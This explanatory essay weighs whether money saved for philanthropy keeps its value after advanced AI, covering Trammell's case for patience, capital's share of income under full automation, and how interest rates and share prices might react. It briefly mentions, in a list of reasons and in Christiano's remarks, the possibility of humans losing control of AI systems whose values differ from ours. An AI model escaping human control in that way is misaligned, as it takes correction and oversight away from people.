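# Will money saved for altruistic use keep its value through the transition to advanced AI?

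## What has to hold for money saved today to do good after advanced AI?

Patient philanthropy means investing money now to give more, or give more effectively, much later. A patient donor might hold shares for thirty years, or leave a fund for trustees to spend in a century or two. Benjamin Franklin, for example, left money for Boston and Philadelphia to invest over generations and then spend on schools. The practice relies on a fairly stable world, in which courts still enforce old property titles, investments earn a return, and there are still problems that money can help with when the donor or trustees spend it.

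Advanced AI could disrupt all of this. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting human work to being able to replace nearly all of it. Full automation means that every good or service has a close substitute made without human labour. At some point, owners might also face expropriation, in which a state, or anyone else with the power to do it, takes property without full payment. Donors who expect a transition soon have to decide whether to spend before it. In 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, disagreed over how the largest of these donors should time their giving.

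### The case for waiting

The modern argument for patience comes from the economist Philip Trammell, whose *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) argues that in most circumstances a patient donor should invest most of his resources. "Patient" here means having little or no pure time preference, which is the habit of counting a benefit for less merely because it comes later.

In a 2020 interview, Phil Trammell explained why a donor might do more good by investing first and giving later (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020). American shares have returned over 7% a year after inflation for the past century, so invested money doubled about every ten years and grew roughly a thousandfold over the century. Doing good also gets more expensive as people grow richer, because an extra dollar helps them less. Trammell thinks investment returns stay ahead of this rising cost because ordinary people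 are impatient. Suppose investments return 6% a year and the cost of giving someone a fixed amount of wellbeing rises by 4% a year. Savers accept the 2% gap because they discount their own future wellbeing by that much each year. A donor who does not discount future wellbeing can do 2% more good for each year of waiting, and the gain compounds.

In an extreme example, Trammell assumes a return of 4.4% and growth of 2%. After 279 years, invested money would have grown about 165,000-fold, while people in rich countries would be 250 times richer. On a standard assumption about how wellbeing rises with income, giving that money to ordinary investors at that point would create more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest today. Trammell does not recommend this and meant the example as a lower bound, since there will surely be better uses for the money than gifts to the rich.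 He also considers a 7% return too optimistic for the long run, because the figure comes from a market that survived, and investors in Russia and Germany have at times lost nearly everything.

Better knowledge is the other usual reason to wait. A donor two hundred years ago could not have paid for anti-malarial bed nets, which did not exist, or used germ theory to work out what else might help. Trammell expects similar advances, and points out that development economics and concern for farmed animals are both young. Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, objected that a thoughtful donor in the 1950s or 1960s could already have worked on preventing nuclear war or eradicating smallpox. Trammell granted some of this but suspected hindsight, because it is easy now to pick out the people who turned out to be right.

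Other donors' behaviour also matters. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models funders who pay for the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest settings, the more patient funders spend nothing early and the less patient spend nothing late. So a patient donor may do best to wait while others are paying, although impatient donors gain an advantage from moving first.

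Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, doubts that the beneficiaries would want donors to invest the money and give it later. A donor could give $10 billion to poor people now, and they could put it in an index fund themselves if they thought that was the best use. If they bought food and medicine instead, it would presumably be because those are worth more to them. Trammell replied that people save too little for their own later lives and for their descendants, and that a donor should do what is best for all of them over time. The disagreement is partly moral, about who should decide when the money is spent, and a forecast of returns would not settle it.

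### When the important time lies ahead

Trammell also favored waiting because some future moment may offer more influence over the long run than the present does. The philosopher Derek Parfit had called the present era the hinge of history, and MacAskill had answered in 2019 that with perhaps a million centuries still to come, any one of them is unlikely to be the most important. Trammell thought that even Parfit's view left room for saving. If the next four centuries were all equally pivotal, he would still invest, because he could spend much more in year 350. The case for spending now depends on a much narrower claim, that this year or the next ten are exceptionally influential. Many people who expect transformative AI within a decade make that claim.

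Trammell added that interest rates may already reflect the danger. If everyone knew that the world faced a 1% yearly risk of extinction, lenders would demand about one percentage point more in interest, and the higher return would offset the reason to give sooner. The offset depends on investors recognizing the risk. Rates did not rise much during the Cuban missile crisis, which Trammell attributed to the public not knowing how close the danger was. A donor who expects a much faster transition than investors do cannot count on the higher return.

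Longtermists, who give great moral weight to effects on the far future, disagree about how soon the crucial time will come. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in effective altruism, argued in *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* (2020) that this disagreement does not settle whether to save or spend, because much of what longtermists call spending is really investment. A grant for research, training or a book may bring in more people and more money later, and he judged that longtermism's resources had grown far faster than the stock market over twenty years. A donor preparing for a distant crisis should therefore choose between a grant and an index fund by asking which is the better investment.

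The inference fails in the other direction too. Someone who expects the critical moment in thirty years may sensibly save until then. Cotton-Barratt tentatively advised both kinds of longtermist to give at the margin, and he was slightly more sympathetic to saving among those who thought the crucial period was near.

One reader of his post objected that no movement can outgrow the world economy forever, so funding its growth today may only bring forward a spurt that would have come anyway, while waiting adds years of market returns. The same reader largely answered this objection by noting that starting early loses nothing if the new recruits will themselves invest for the same ends once the spurt is over. But the recruits have to stay loyal to the goal and be able to switch to whatever later proves most useful, and people are often harder to redirect than cash. Full automation would widen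 that difference because machines would replace trained researchers.

### Two meanings of "money won't matter"

People who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, often say that money won't matter after AGI arrives. They may mean that the economy will no longer use money, or that saving now to spend then is a poor strategy even if money survives. People arguing about the claim can easily have different meanings in mind.

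L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, took aim at the first meaning in an essay on what happens to power when labour loses its value. Prices carry information between people who trade, he wrote, and even a very rich economy has finite resources to allocate, so money should persist unless a single AI system plans everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, answered in the LessWrong comments on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that he and others had meant the second. He gave these reasons:

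- The economy after AGI might be a command economy, with no use for money.
- Humans might lose control of the AI systems.
- Whoever controls the systems might redistribute wealth, either to make society more equal or to reward people in favour with the leaders of the AI project.
- A war over AGI, for example between the United States and China, might kill the saver along with many others.
- Personal wants might become so cheap to satisfy that extra wealth adds little, with planets selling for the price of a house today.
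- Altruistic savings would compete with everybody else's savings, perhaps a hundred trillion dollars, whereas only billions now compete to influence how AI develops.

L Rudolf L accepted nearly all of this and held a similar view on whether to save, though he gave less weight to the command economy. He said he had never been writing about whether to save, and that his opening line about money had probably misled readers.

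The fifth reason applies much less to altruists than to people saving for themselves. Another commenter in the thread distinguished wants that a modest sum can satisfy, such as comfort, from preferences that more resources would keep helping to satisfy. A second planet would add little to its owner's quality of life, but someone who wants as many beings as possible to live well could still use it.

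OpenAI has raised a version of this doubt with investors. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company in which, it said, investors could earn a limited return and anything above the limit would belong to the original nonprofit. In a notice to investors in a later entity, OpenAI Global, LLC, it advised them to view their stake "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Companies write such notices partly to protect themselves, and OpenAI did not predict that money would be worthless.

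The notice is now out of date. In 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. By June 2026 the company was valued at $852 billion and had filed confidential papers for a possible public share sale, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*.

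### Putting the conditions together

A simple product brings these considerations onto one scale. In terms of the good that a dollar does today, a saved sum W is worth

**W × p × R × u**

where p is the chance that whoever holds power later honours the owner's claim, R is the real return, written as a total multiple after inflation, and u is the good that a real dollar does later relative to a dollar now. Spending the money today is worth W. Saving therefore beats spending when p × R × u exceeds 1.

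A donor with $1 million might see an even chance of keeping it (p = 0.5), expect it to grow tenfold (R = 10, which takes about 34 years at 7%) and think a later dollar will do a tenth as much good as one spent today (u = 0.1). The product of these is 0.5, so saving the million does as much expected good as spending $500,000 today. With the same p and R, saving would break even if a later dollar did a fifth as much good as one spent today.

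The first four of Kokotajlo's reasons mostly lower p, and the last two lower u. None of them gives much cause to expect a low R, so someone can expect very high returns on AI shares and still think saving is a bad plan.

Bouchard's second argument against patience also fits this form. A donor with $10 billion today could save at least 1,818,000 lives at up to $5,500 each. Invested at 7% for a century, the money would grow 868-fold, to $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries had by then reached today's American income, and saving a life there cost $7.5 million, the larger fund would save only 1,157,000. R is then 868 and u is about 0.0007, so with p at 1 the product is 0.64. Trammell once guessed, very tentatively, that institutions built to last lose their money or their purpose at about half a percent a year, which over a century would put p near 0.61 and the product near 0.39. The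 result depends on how fast poor countries catch up, as Bouchard concedes, and an AI-driven boom would presumably make them catch up faster.

The value of u also depends on what the donor wants to buy. The absolute sum matters for food or medicine, but the donor's share of world wealth matters more for political influence or anything else in fixed supply. Wiblin and colleagues calculated that a fund earning 7% a year grows about 750,000-fold over two hundred years, but its share of world wealth rises only 52-fold if that return is two points above the growth of the world economy. A donor whose impact depends entirely on share would have to set u low enough to bring R × u down to 52.

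Average returns can overstate how much good saved money will do. Trammell noted that an even chance of earning either nothing or 10% a year has a higher average payoff than a certain 5%, because of compounding. Over a century, the gamble multiplies the money by almost 6,900 on average, against 131 for the certain return. He took this as a reason to save under uncertainty. Lempel pointed out that if nobody seizes the money and returns are enormous, the world will also have money to spare, so one more dollar may do little.

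The three factors are correlated, so a donor cannot estimate the average of each separately and multiply them. Suppose the donor with $1 million faces two equally likely futures, with p at 0.5 in both. In a boom, R is 19 and u is 0.01. In a slow transition, R is 1 and u is 0.19. R and u still average 10 and 0.1, and multiplying those averages by p gives 0.5 as before. But R × u is 0.19 in each future, so the true value of saving is 0.095, less than a fifth of the first answer.

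The correlation could run the other way, because a boom might open up very large and valuable projects that nobody can fund today. If u is 0.19 in the future where R is 19, and 0.01 in the slow one, the value rises to about 0.9. p may also vary across futures, since a government has most to gain from seizing AI shares where they have grown most. It is safer to estimate p, R and u together for each future, multiply them, and then average the products across futures, weighted by probability.

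## Why would owners of capital receive most income once machines can do all the work?

An economy's income goes partly to people for their work and partly to the owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and the financial claims on them. The owners' part, called the capital share, has historically been between 20% and 40% in rich countries. A donor who saves for the long run owns a small piece of the world's capital, so the return on those savings, R, depends heavily on what capital as a whole will earn.

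The best-known recent argument that owners of capital will one day receive nearly all income comes from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025 by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It applies the economist Thomas Piketty's theory of inequality to a world in which machines can do all the work. Piketty argued in 2013 that the rich pull further ahead with each generation, because they save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

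### Why accumulation has raised wages so far

Suppose a factory owner saves more and buys another machine. Her income rises, but the new machine adds less than the last one did because there are only so many workers to run it. It also slightly lowers what other owners can earn from similar equipment. Wages rise because each worker has more equipment to use, which makes an hour of work more valuable.

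Owners as a group can lose from this. Trammell and Patel compare them to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. Any one of them gets richer by digging a new oasis. But if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that they earn less in total, even though they have far more to sell, and everyone else gets cheap water.

Capital and labour are gross complements when more capital lowers the capital share, as in the desert, and gross substitutes when more capital raises it. The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. If labour becomes 1% dearer relative to capital, σ is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to labour they use. Economists often build it into a constant-elasticity production function:

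**Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight on capital. If competition pays each input what its last unit adds to output, then

**capital share = aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]**

In this example, capital (K) and labour (L) are measured in units that make both start at 1, and a is 1/3, so owners begin with 33% of income. Capital then grows 100-fold while labour stays fixed.

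| σ | Capital share afterwards | Output | Wages | Return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times the start | 2.2 times | 0.02% of the start |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times | 5% |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times | 4 times | 40% |

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and K^ρ is 1/100, so the capital share is 0.0033 / (0.0033 + 0.667), or about 0.5%. Owners then earn about 2% of what they earned before, even though they have a hundred times as many machines. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and K^ρ is 10, so the share is 3.33 / (3.33 + 0.667), or about 83%. The middle row is the limit as σ approaches 1, known as the Cobb–Douglas case, in which the capital share stays constant.

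Wages rise in every row, and more at σ = 2 than at σ = 0.5. Workers can therefore get much richer while their share of income falls sharply. Trammell and Patel accept this and say absolute wages might be very high even after full automation.

### The evidence against Piketty's history

Piketty's account requires σ to have been above 1 for centuries, but most estimates are below 1. Trammell and Patel rely partly on *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), which pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. Its estimate of the long-run elasticity is between 0.45 and 0.87. Across that range, the 100-fold rise in capital described above would leave owners with between 0.2% and 20% of income.

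A later and larger review, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies. Their average was 0.9, but correcting for two common choices of method and for publication bias, the tendency of some results to be published more easily than others, lowered it to 0.3, below the earlier review's figure. Although their estimates differ quite a bit, both reviews reject the Cobb–Douglas case and put σ below 1.

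Trammell and Patel add several less direct arguments:

- The capital share stayed roughly constant for a long time while capital grew enormously. That would be a coincidence if the two inputs were easy to swap, and it is what one would expect if production needs both.
- Among countries using the most advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.
- Inventors mostly look for ways to save labour. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 equivalent robots, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better, so inventors would mostly work on saving capital.
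- If capital could already do without labour, each advance in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate. The leading economies have instead grown at a fairly steady pace for centuries.

Trammell and Patel describe Piketty's own evidence as coming from Britain and France. In the middle of the twentieth century, both countries had less capital relative to output than before or since, yet capital's share of income dipped when it should have risen. Trammell and Patel offer other explanations. Both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and war had destroyed so much of it that owners could rebuild for a while without driving down returns. One reanalysis, which leaves out housing and adjusts for depreciation and prices, also found that capital and its share of income did move in opposite directions. Piketty's evidence is also limited compared with the rest of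 the record, since it covers only two countries over a few decades.

All of this evidence comes from economies in which production required some human labor. It supports the view that capital accumulation used to correct itself, but we can't infer from it whether the correction will continue once machines can work without people.

### What full automation changes

Even highly automated industries depend on labour further back in their supply chains. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (June 2026), Trammell said that capital earns only about half the value of American computers and electronics once one counts the work that went into the parts and machines. The rest goes to people in the supply chain. He expects capital's share to eventually reach 100% for at least some goods.

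Under full automation, which he and Patel take to include abundant capital, robots can run the factories that build more robots. An extra machine no longer needs a worker to operate it, so its return stays high as machines multiply, and their owners' income grows faster than total wages. In the formula, σ is now above 1 and K keeps growing, so the capital share approaches 1.

Other economists have reached the same conclusion with different models. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which computing power can perform all economically valuable work. People may still do some of the tasks that growth doesn't depend on, but their wages settle at the cost of the computing that would reproduce their work, and labour's share of GDP goes to zero as computing expands. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe the transition as a race between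 automation and capital accumulation. They also find that if there are always enough still more complex tasks, work is never fully automated, people always have something to do, and wages may rise forever.

### What this would mean for savers

Most people who build wealth today save it from wages, investing part of their pay while young and living on the savings when old. The capital they leave in the economy raises the next generation's pay. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working after full automation. If wages are a tiny share of total income, someone who starts with nothing can't save enough from them to catch up with people who already own capital. A child's eventual wealth would depend on how much her parents had per child and how much of it they passed on.

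Family fortunes have usually shrunk because an heir spent them, and a talented descendant could sometimes earn the money back. Under full automation nobody could, so a large donation would be close to irreversible. Today a donor can often give away most of a fortune and still earn more.

Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held their wealth in the same index fund, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 1. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice, richer people own more of the assets likely to gain most.

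From there, Trammell and Patel expect wealth to concentrate among owners who start out rich, save nearly everything and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving. Among investors who save equally, those who closely follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, end up richest over a very long time. They take substantial risks but avoid any that could wipe them out. A small saver who wants a noticeable share of future wealth would have to take more risk than the rule allows, and would probably lose everything.

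Charitable foundations could come to own a larger share of the world's wealth. American law generally makes them spend at least 5% of their assets each year, which at ordinary returns uses up most of what they earn. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5% after full automation, so the rule would hardly constrain them. If capital returned 50% a year and the average owner spent 10% of her wealth each year, her wealth would grow by 40% a year. A foundation that paid out 5% would grow by 45%, and its share of world wealth would double in about twenty years.

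The foundation gains only by spending less than other owners do. If the others spent nothing, its share would halve in about twenty years. Trammell and Patel's argument suggests that such savers would come to own most of the world, so the foundation's advantage might not last.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument years earlier with a simpler model. In it, whoever controls resources now uses them to produce the next period's resources, and controls those too. Owners who spend on other things gradually lose their share, until very patient owners hold nearly everything and the shares stop changing. In such a world, a 1% share of all resources today could remain 1% for a very long time.

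Christiano called this model naive and at odds with history. He thought it had failed because people have always been the most valuable resource, and nobody can own the next generation or dictate what it will want. But whoever produces or buys machines, land or ideas can usually keep control of them, so cheap machine intelligence might bring the world much closer to the model. He found this plausible but far from certain, and he worried that the shares might first shift towards machines with values unlike ours.

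On his podcast, Patel gave another explanation for why the Rockefellers don't already own everything. Investors a century ago had no index funds, and a small fraction of the companies that existed then account for most of the value today, so heirs who didn't invest in those few fell behind. Trammell added that other heirs squandered the money or put it into foundations that spent it. A patient fund could avoid some of these mistakes now, as long as ordinary investors can still invest in the fastest-growing companies.

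### Money as a way to get things done

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L was more concerned with who can get things done than with capital's share of income. He starts from the difficulty of buying talent with money today. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, the year he founded the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later and had much less funding for most of its history, but it still easily beat Blue Origin. Rich people struggle to recognise exceptional ability in fields they don't know, there is little of it to hire, and the best people often care more about their own projects than about pay.

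AI that replaces labour would remove these obstacles. Anyone with enough computing power could run a thousand copies of the best AI researcher on whatever project they chose. A venture fund could finance hundreds of AI-run companies without finding any founders. This is one of the better reasons for altruists to save, since many charitable projects today are shorter of capable people than of money. But everyone else with money could hire the same researchers, so a donor competing with them for influence would gain much less.

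The same change takes away the main source of power for people without money. Talented outsiders could no longer upend the existing order by starting a company or making a scientific discovery. States would also lose a reason to look after their citizens. For two centuries they have needed educated workers and willing soldiers, who could force concessions by striking or mutinying. A government whose economy and army run on AI needs neither. L Rudolf L doubted that redistribution would make up for this, because past large reductions in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. He concluded that those who hold significant capital when the change comes would have a permanent advantage.

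### Poor countries and the value of a later gift

Nations could get stuck in the same way as individuals. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of workers and could make them far more productive by importing equipment and know-how. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could halt or reverse this convergence. Many developing countries compete in world markets with cheap labour and natural resources, and AI may reduce the need for both. Some could end up poorer in absolute terms.

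Trammell and Patel argue that after full automation, each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. Oil-rich states might do better, but natural resources account for only around 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of the resource wealth in poor countries.

An end to catch-up growth would affect u, the good that a later dollar does relative to one given now. Bouchard's case against waiting assumed that the poorest countries would reach today's American income within a century, which would make lives there very expensive to save. If catch-up growth ends, some of the world's poor may still be cheap to help, and a donor who waited would have lost less. But the forecast is also a reason to give now, while added capital can still make underused workers more productive.

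### Does labour's share have to reach zero?

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could push σ above 1 and greatly raise the capital share. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he objects to the further claim that the share would reach 100%. He sees two ways this could happen and thinks both need extreme assumptions.

One is perfect substitution (an infinite σ), which he says would make labour worthless however much capital there was. That doesn't seem to follow. With an infinite σ, the production function becomes Y = aK + (1 − a)L, so wages stay the same as capital grows. In the example above, a 100-fold rise in capital would raise the capital share to 98%, and only further accumulation would bring it closer to 100%. For labour to become nearly worthless, the machines that replace it must also become very cheap, as computing does in Restrepo's model.

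Albrecht's objection to the other route, endless accumulation, is stronger. Owners keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation plus whatever savers demand for waiting. He suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better models make it obsolete, and that savers might want another 3%. For accumulation to continue forever, new capital would then have to return more than 33% a year, however much capital already existed. If the return fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income.

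This is demanding under the production function. At σ = 2, the return on capital falls toward a third of its starting level as K grows, so it would have to start at 99% to stay above 33% for good. Trammell and Patel would presumably answer that technology keeps improving, and that robots that get better at building robots raise the return at every level of K. Albrecht argues that the same progress makes existing robots obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel agree that depreciation will probably rise, but nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger. If accumulation stopped because land or energy ran short, much of the income would go to the owners of land and energy, which wouldn't help workers much.

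Whether capital receives nearly all income matters less to savers than the argument might suggest. If capital's share were 75%, existing owners would still have gained enormously relative to workers, although someone who started saving later could still earn and save something. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, similarly argue that inequality could grow a great deal even if many well-paid jobs remain.

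### Will people keep paying for other people?

Other critics accept that machines could make everything but doubt that people would want only what machines make. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues this in *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his newsletter, Stratechery. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture. Two centuries later about 1% did, and the rest had other jobs, including some, such as podcasting, that nobody in 1810 could have pictured. Thompson expects people to keep wanting, and paying for, human art, conversation and romance. He also asks why it would matter who owns the robots if everyone's material wants were met, though that is a weak objection for someone saving to help others.

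Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, develops this idea in *What will be scarce?*. He expects spending to move into a "relational sector", where a human being is part of what the customer buys. He includes nursing, teaching, therapy and hospitality as well as the arts. When farming became cheap, people spent the savings on other things, and research he cites attributes over 75% of such historical shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changes in relative prices. Rich households already spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods.

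In one of Imas's experiments, people bid on art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but raised that of an AI-generated print by only 21%. Imas takes this as a sign that buyers see anything AI has touched as reproducible. He concludes that labour's share of income may well fall but will remain substantial.

Trammell agrees that standard models underrate this possibility. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), written for a research organisation that studies the transition, he gives an example with only a mild taste for human services. A person's wellbeing is

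**u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)**

where K is now her consumption of machine-made goods and L her consumption of human services. Machine goods can give her up to 10 units of wellbeing, and human services at most 1. Hold L at 1. If prices follow the value of the last unit consumed, human services take about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. She has so many machine goods that another one is almost worthless to her, and nearly all her money goes to people.

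He still expects the labour share to fall towards zero, mainly because the range of machine-made goods will keep growing. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything on singers. Singers' share of spending is still negligible today, because people invented cars, phones and much else that no number of horses could replace. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of GDP. Human services also take up the customer's time, and people give up more by spending an evening with a human performer as the alternatives improve.

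Imas thinks singers are the wrong comparison. On Patel's podcast, he described a doctor whose patients still want to hear the diagnosis from a person, even though machines have taken over the paperwork and analysis. Such jobs make up far more of the economy than concerts do. But he said economists have no good data on how much extra people would pay to keep a human in these jobs, and he wouldn't make a firm prediction without it. Trammell also allows that the outcome could go either way.

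Trammell has a further argument that doesn't depend on typical tastes. Some people always want more capital, perhaps because they want political influence, a very long life or, if they are utilitarians, as many happy minds as possible. They have more reason to save, so in the long run they would own most of the wealth, and their spending would decide the capital share. Imas replied that the tycoons of the past ended up building libraries, and that people who simply want to accumulate are rare. But Trammell's argument requires only a few such people, including altruists who save for the far future, provided they or their institutions last long enough.

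If Imas is right, savers would have to be careful about how they measure R. Trammell said on the podcast that one robot this year might become a hundred next year, while the number of ballerinas stays the same. The price of robots would then be falling fast, and a fund with a spectacular return measured in robots might have a very ordinary return measured in dance performances or hours of nursing. A donor who plans to pay for machine-made vaccines could therefore benefit much more from the boom than one who plans to pay for human carers.

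## What would happen to shares, bonds, houses and gold along the way?

If courts and governments keep respecting property throughout the transition, owners of capital as a group could do extremely well. Individual savers could still lose badly by holding the wrong assets or having to sell at a bad moment. Once investors expected very fast growth, the effect on shares, bonds, land and gold would depend largely on the real interest rate, which is the return on lending after inflation.

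### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

Economists usually connect interest rates with growth through the Ramsey rule:

**r = δ + γg**

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, δ is impatience (pure time preference), and γ is aversion to uneven consumption. If γ is 2, someone who becomes 1% richer values an extra dollar about 2% less.

People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save and want to borrow against their future income. They can't all borrow at once, so the interest rate rises until enough of them are willing to lend. With δ at 1% and γ at 2, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 5%, and growth of 30% gives 61%.

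*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this rule to AI. Its benchmark for transformative AI that goes well is 30% yearly growth, which implies a real interest rate of 31% when γ is 1, far above anything in modern experience.

AI that goes badly would also raise interest rates. Extinction risk adds to δ in the formula, so lenders who recognised it would demand the extra interest that Trammell described. There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. But nobody has been able to observe how saving changes across a whole economy when people expect extinction.

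If investors expected either outcome soon, long-term interest rates should already be high. *AGI and the EMH*, an earlier version of the argument by the same three economists, pointed out that they were not. The American ten-year real rate was 1.6%, and in 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. The paper concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. In March 2026, rates still didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, and Halperin discussed the reasons in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*.

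The argument works only if growth expectations move interest rates. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship, but most had to guess the inflation investors expected. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields are already real, and professional forecasts for 89 countries. Where forecasters expected one percentage point more growth over ten years, real rates on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 points higher. With ordinary bonds, adjusted for forecast inflation, the difference was about 0.2 points. When they compared changes in forecasts with changes in rates, the effect averaged about 0.5 points.

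The relationship is statistically clear, but growth forecasts explain only 1% to 27% of the variation in rates in these comparisons of levels, and none of the countries expected growth anywhere near 30%. If 0.5 is a good estimate of γ, a jump from 2% to 30% growth would raise the real interest rate by 14 percentage points, compared with 56 if γ is 2, and either increase would be a huge shock to bondholders.

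### What bonds have done when AI improved

Bond prices around AI announcements are a more direct test, and so far they have moved the other way. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around the dates of 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

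Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by how forecasters on the site Metaculus reacted. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around some releases and later around others. Yields fell mostly around releases where the date moved earlier. The pattern did not depend on any one, two or three releases, and it largely remained after controlling for other economic news.

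Read through the Ramsey rule with γ at 2, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or a world too rich for money to matter, by 0.098 points. It would be strange for better AI to make investors expect slower growth, so Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations:

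- AI might enrich people who own shares and leave the buyers of safe bonds expecting to consume less.
- The gains might go to wealthy households that save a lot and want somewhere safe to put the money.
- Faster growth might improve the American government's finances and make its bonds safer.

Their data can't show which of these is right. But the results suggest investors take transformative AI seriously, which weakens the claim that low rates show they have dismissed it.

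Uncertainty about growth could also hold rates down, because it leads people to save more as a precaution. The formula then becomes r = δ + γg − ½γ²v, where v is the variance of growth. With γ at 2, the standard deviation of growth would have to be about 53 percentage points to cancel the entire effect of a jump from 2% to 30% growth. Andrews and Farboodi find that uncertainty about consumption played little part in the falls they measured.

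The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models of how the prospect of AI affects interest rates, one in which they rise and another in which they fall. The first, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumes that when transformative AI arrives, households receive AI labour in proportion to the wealth they hold at that moment. Households therefore compete to accumulate capital beforehand, and they accept a low return on it because it also secures their later share of AI labour. Lending the money instead means giving up that advantage, so lenders demand a higher interest rate. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

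The race to save could happen years before the technology exists, since it depends only on what people expect. One household can increase its share of wealth only if another's falls, so everyone can save much more and still end up with the same share as before. A donor who started late or saved less than others would end up with a smaller share.

Maresca's later model gives nearly the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors get for holding shares, widens from 6% to over 20%. In this model, the households whose saving determines the price of safe bonds need not be the ones who gain from the boom. Under this model, a donor would do better with shares, because a bond would keep its price but miss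 nearly all the growth.

Professional investors don't agree on the direction of real interest rates either. The bond manager PIMCO thinks AI may lower them in the medium term, by increasing precautionary saving and improving the outlook for government finances, even if it raises growth in the long run. A donor who bets against long-term bonds because of AI therefore needs to be right about both when it will arrive and who will gain from it.

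### How shares could fall while dividends boom

A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at the interest rate. Leaving aside any extra return for risk, if next year's dividend is D and dividends grow at rate g forever, then

**price = D / (r − g)**

If δ is 1%, γ is 2 and dividends grow at the same rate as the economy, 2% growth gives an interest rate of 5%. The interest rate is then 3 percentage points above the growth rate, so the share sells for about 33 times its annual dividend. At 30% growth, the interest rate is 61%, the difference is 31 points, and the share sells for about 3 times its annual dividend. Its price would fall by about 90% when investors learned of the boom, even though they would now expect much higher dividends.

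A temporary or delayed boom would also lower the share's price. If growth ran at 30% for ten years and then returned to 2%, the share would be worth only about 4.6 years' dividends at the start of the boom. News of a permanent boom starting in ten years would cut the price from 33 years' dividends to about 11.

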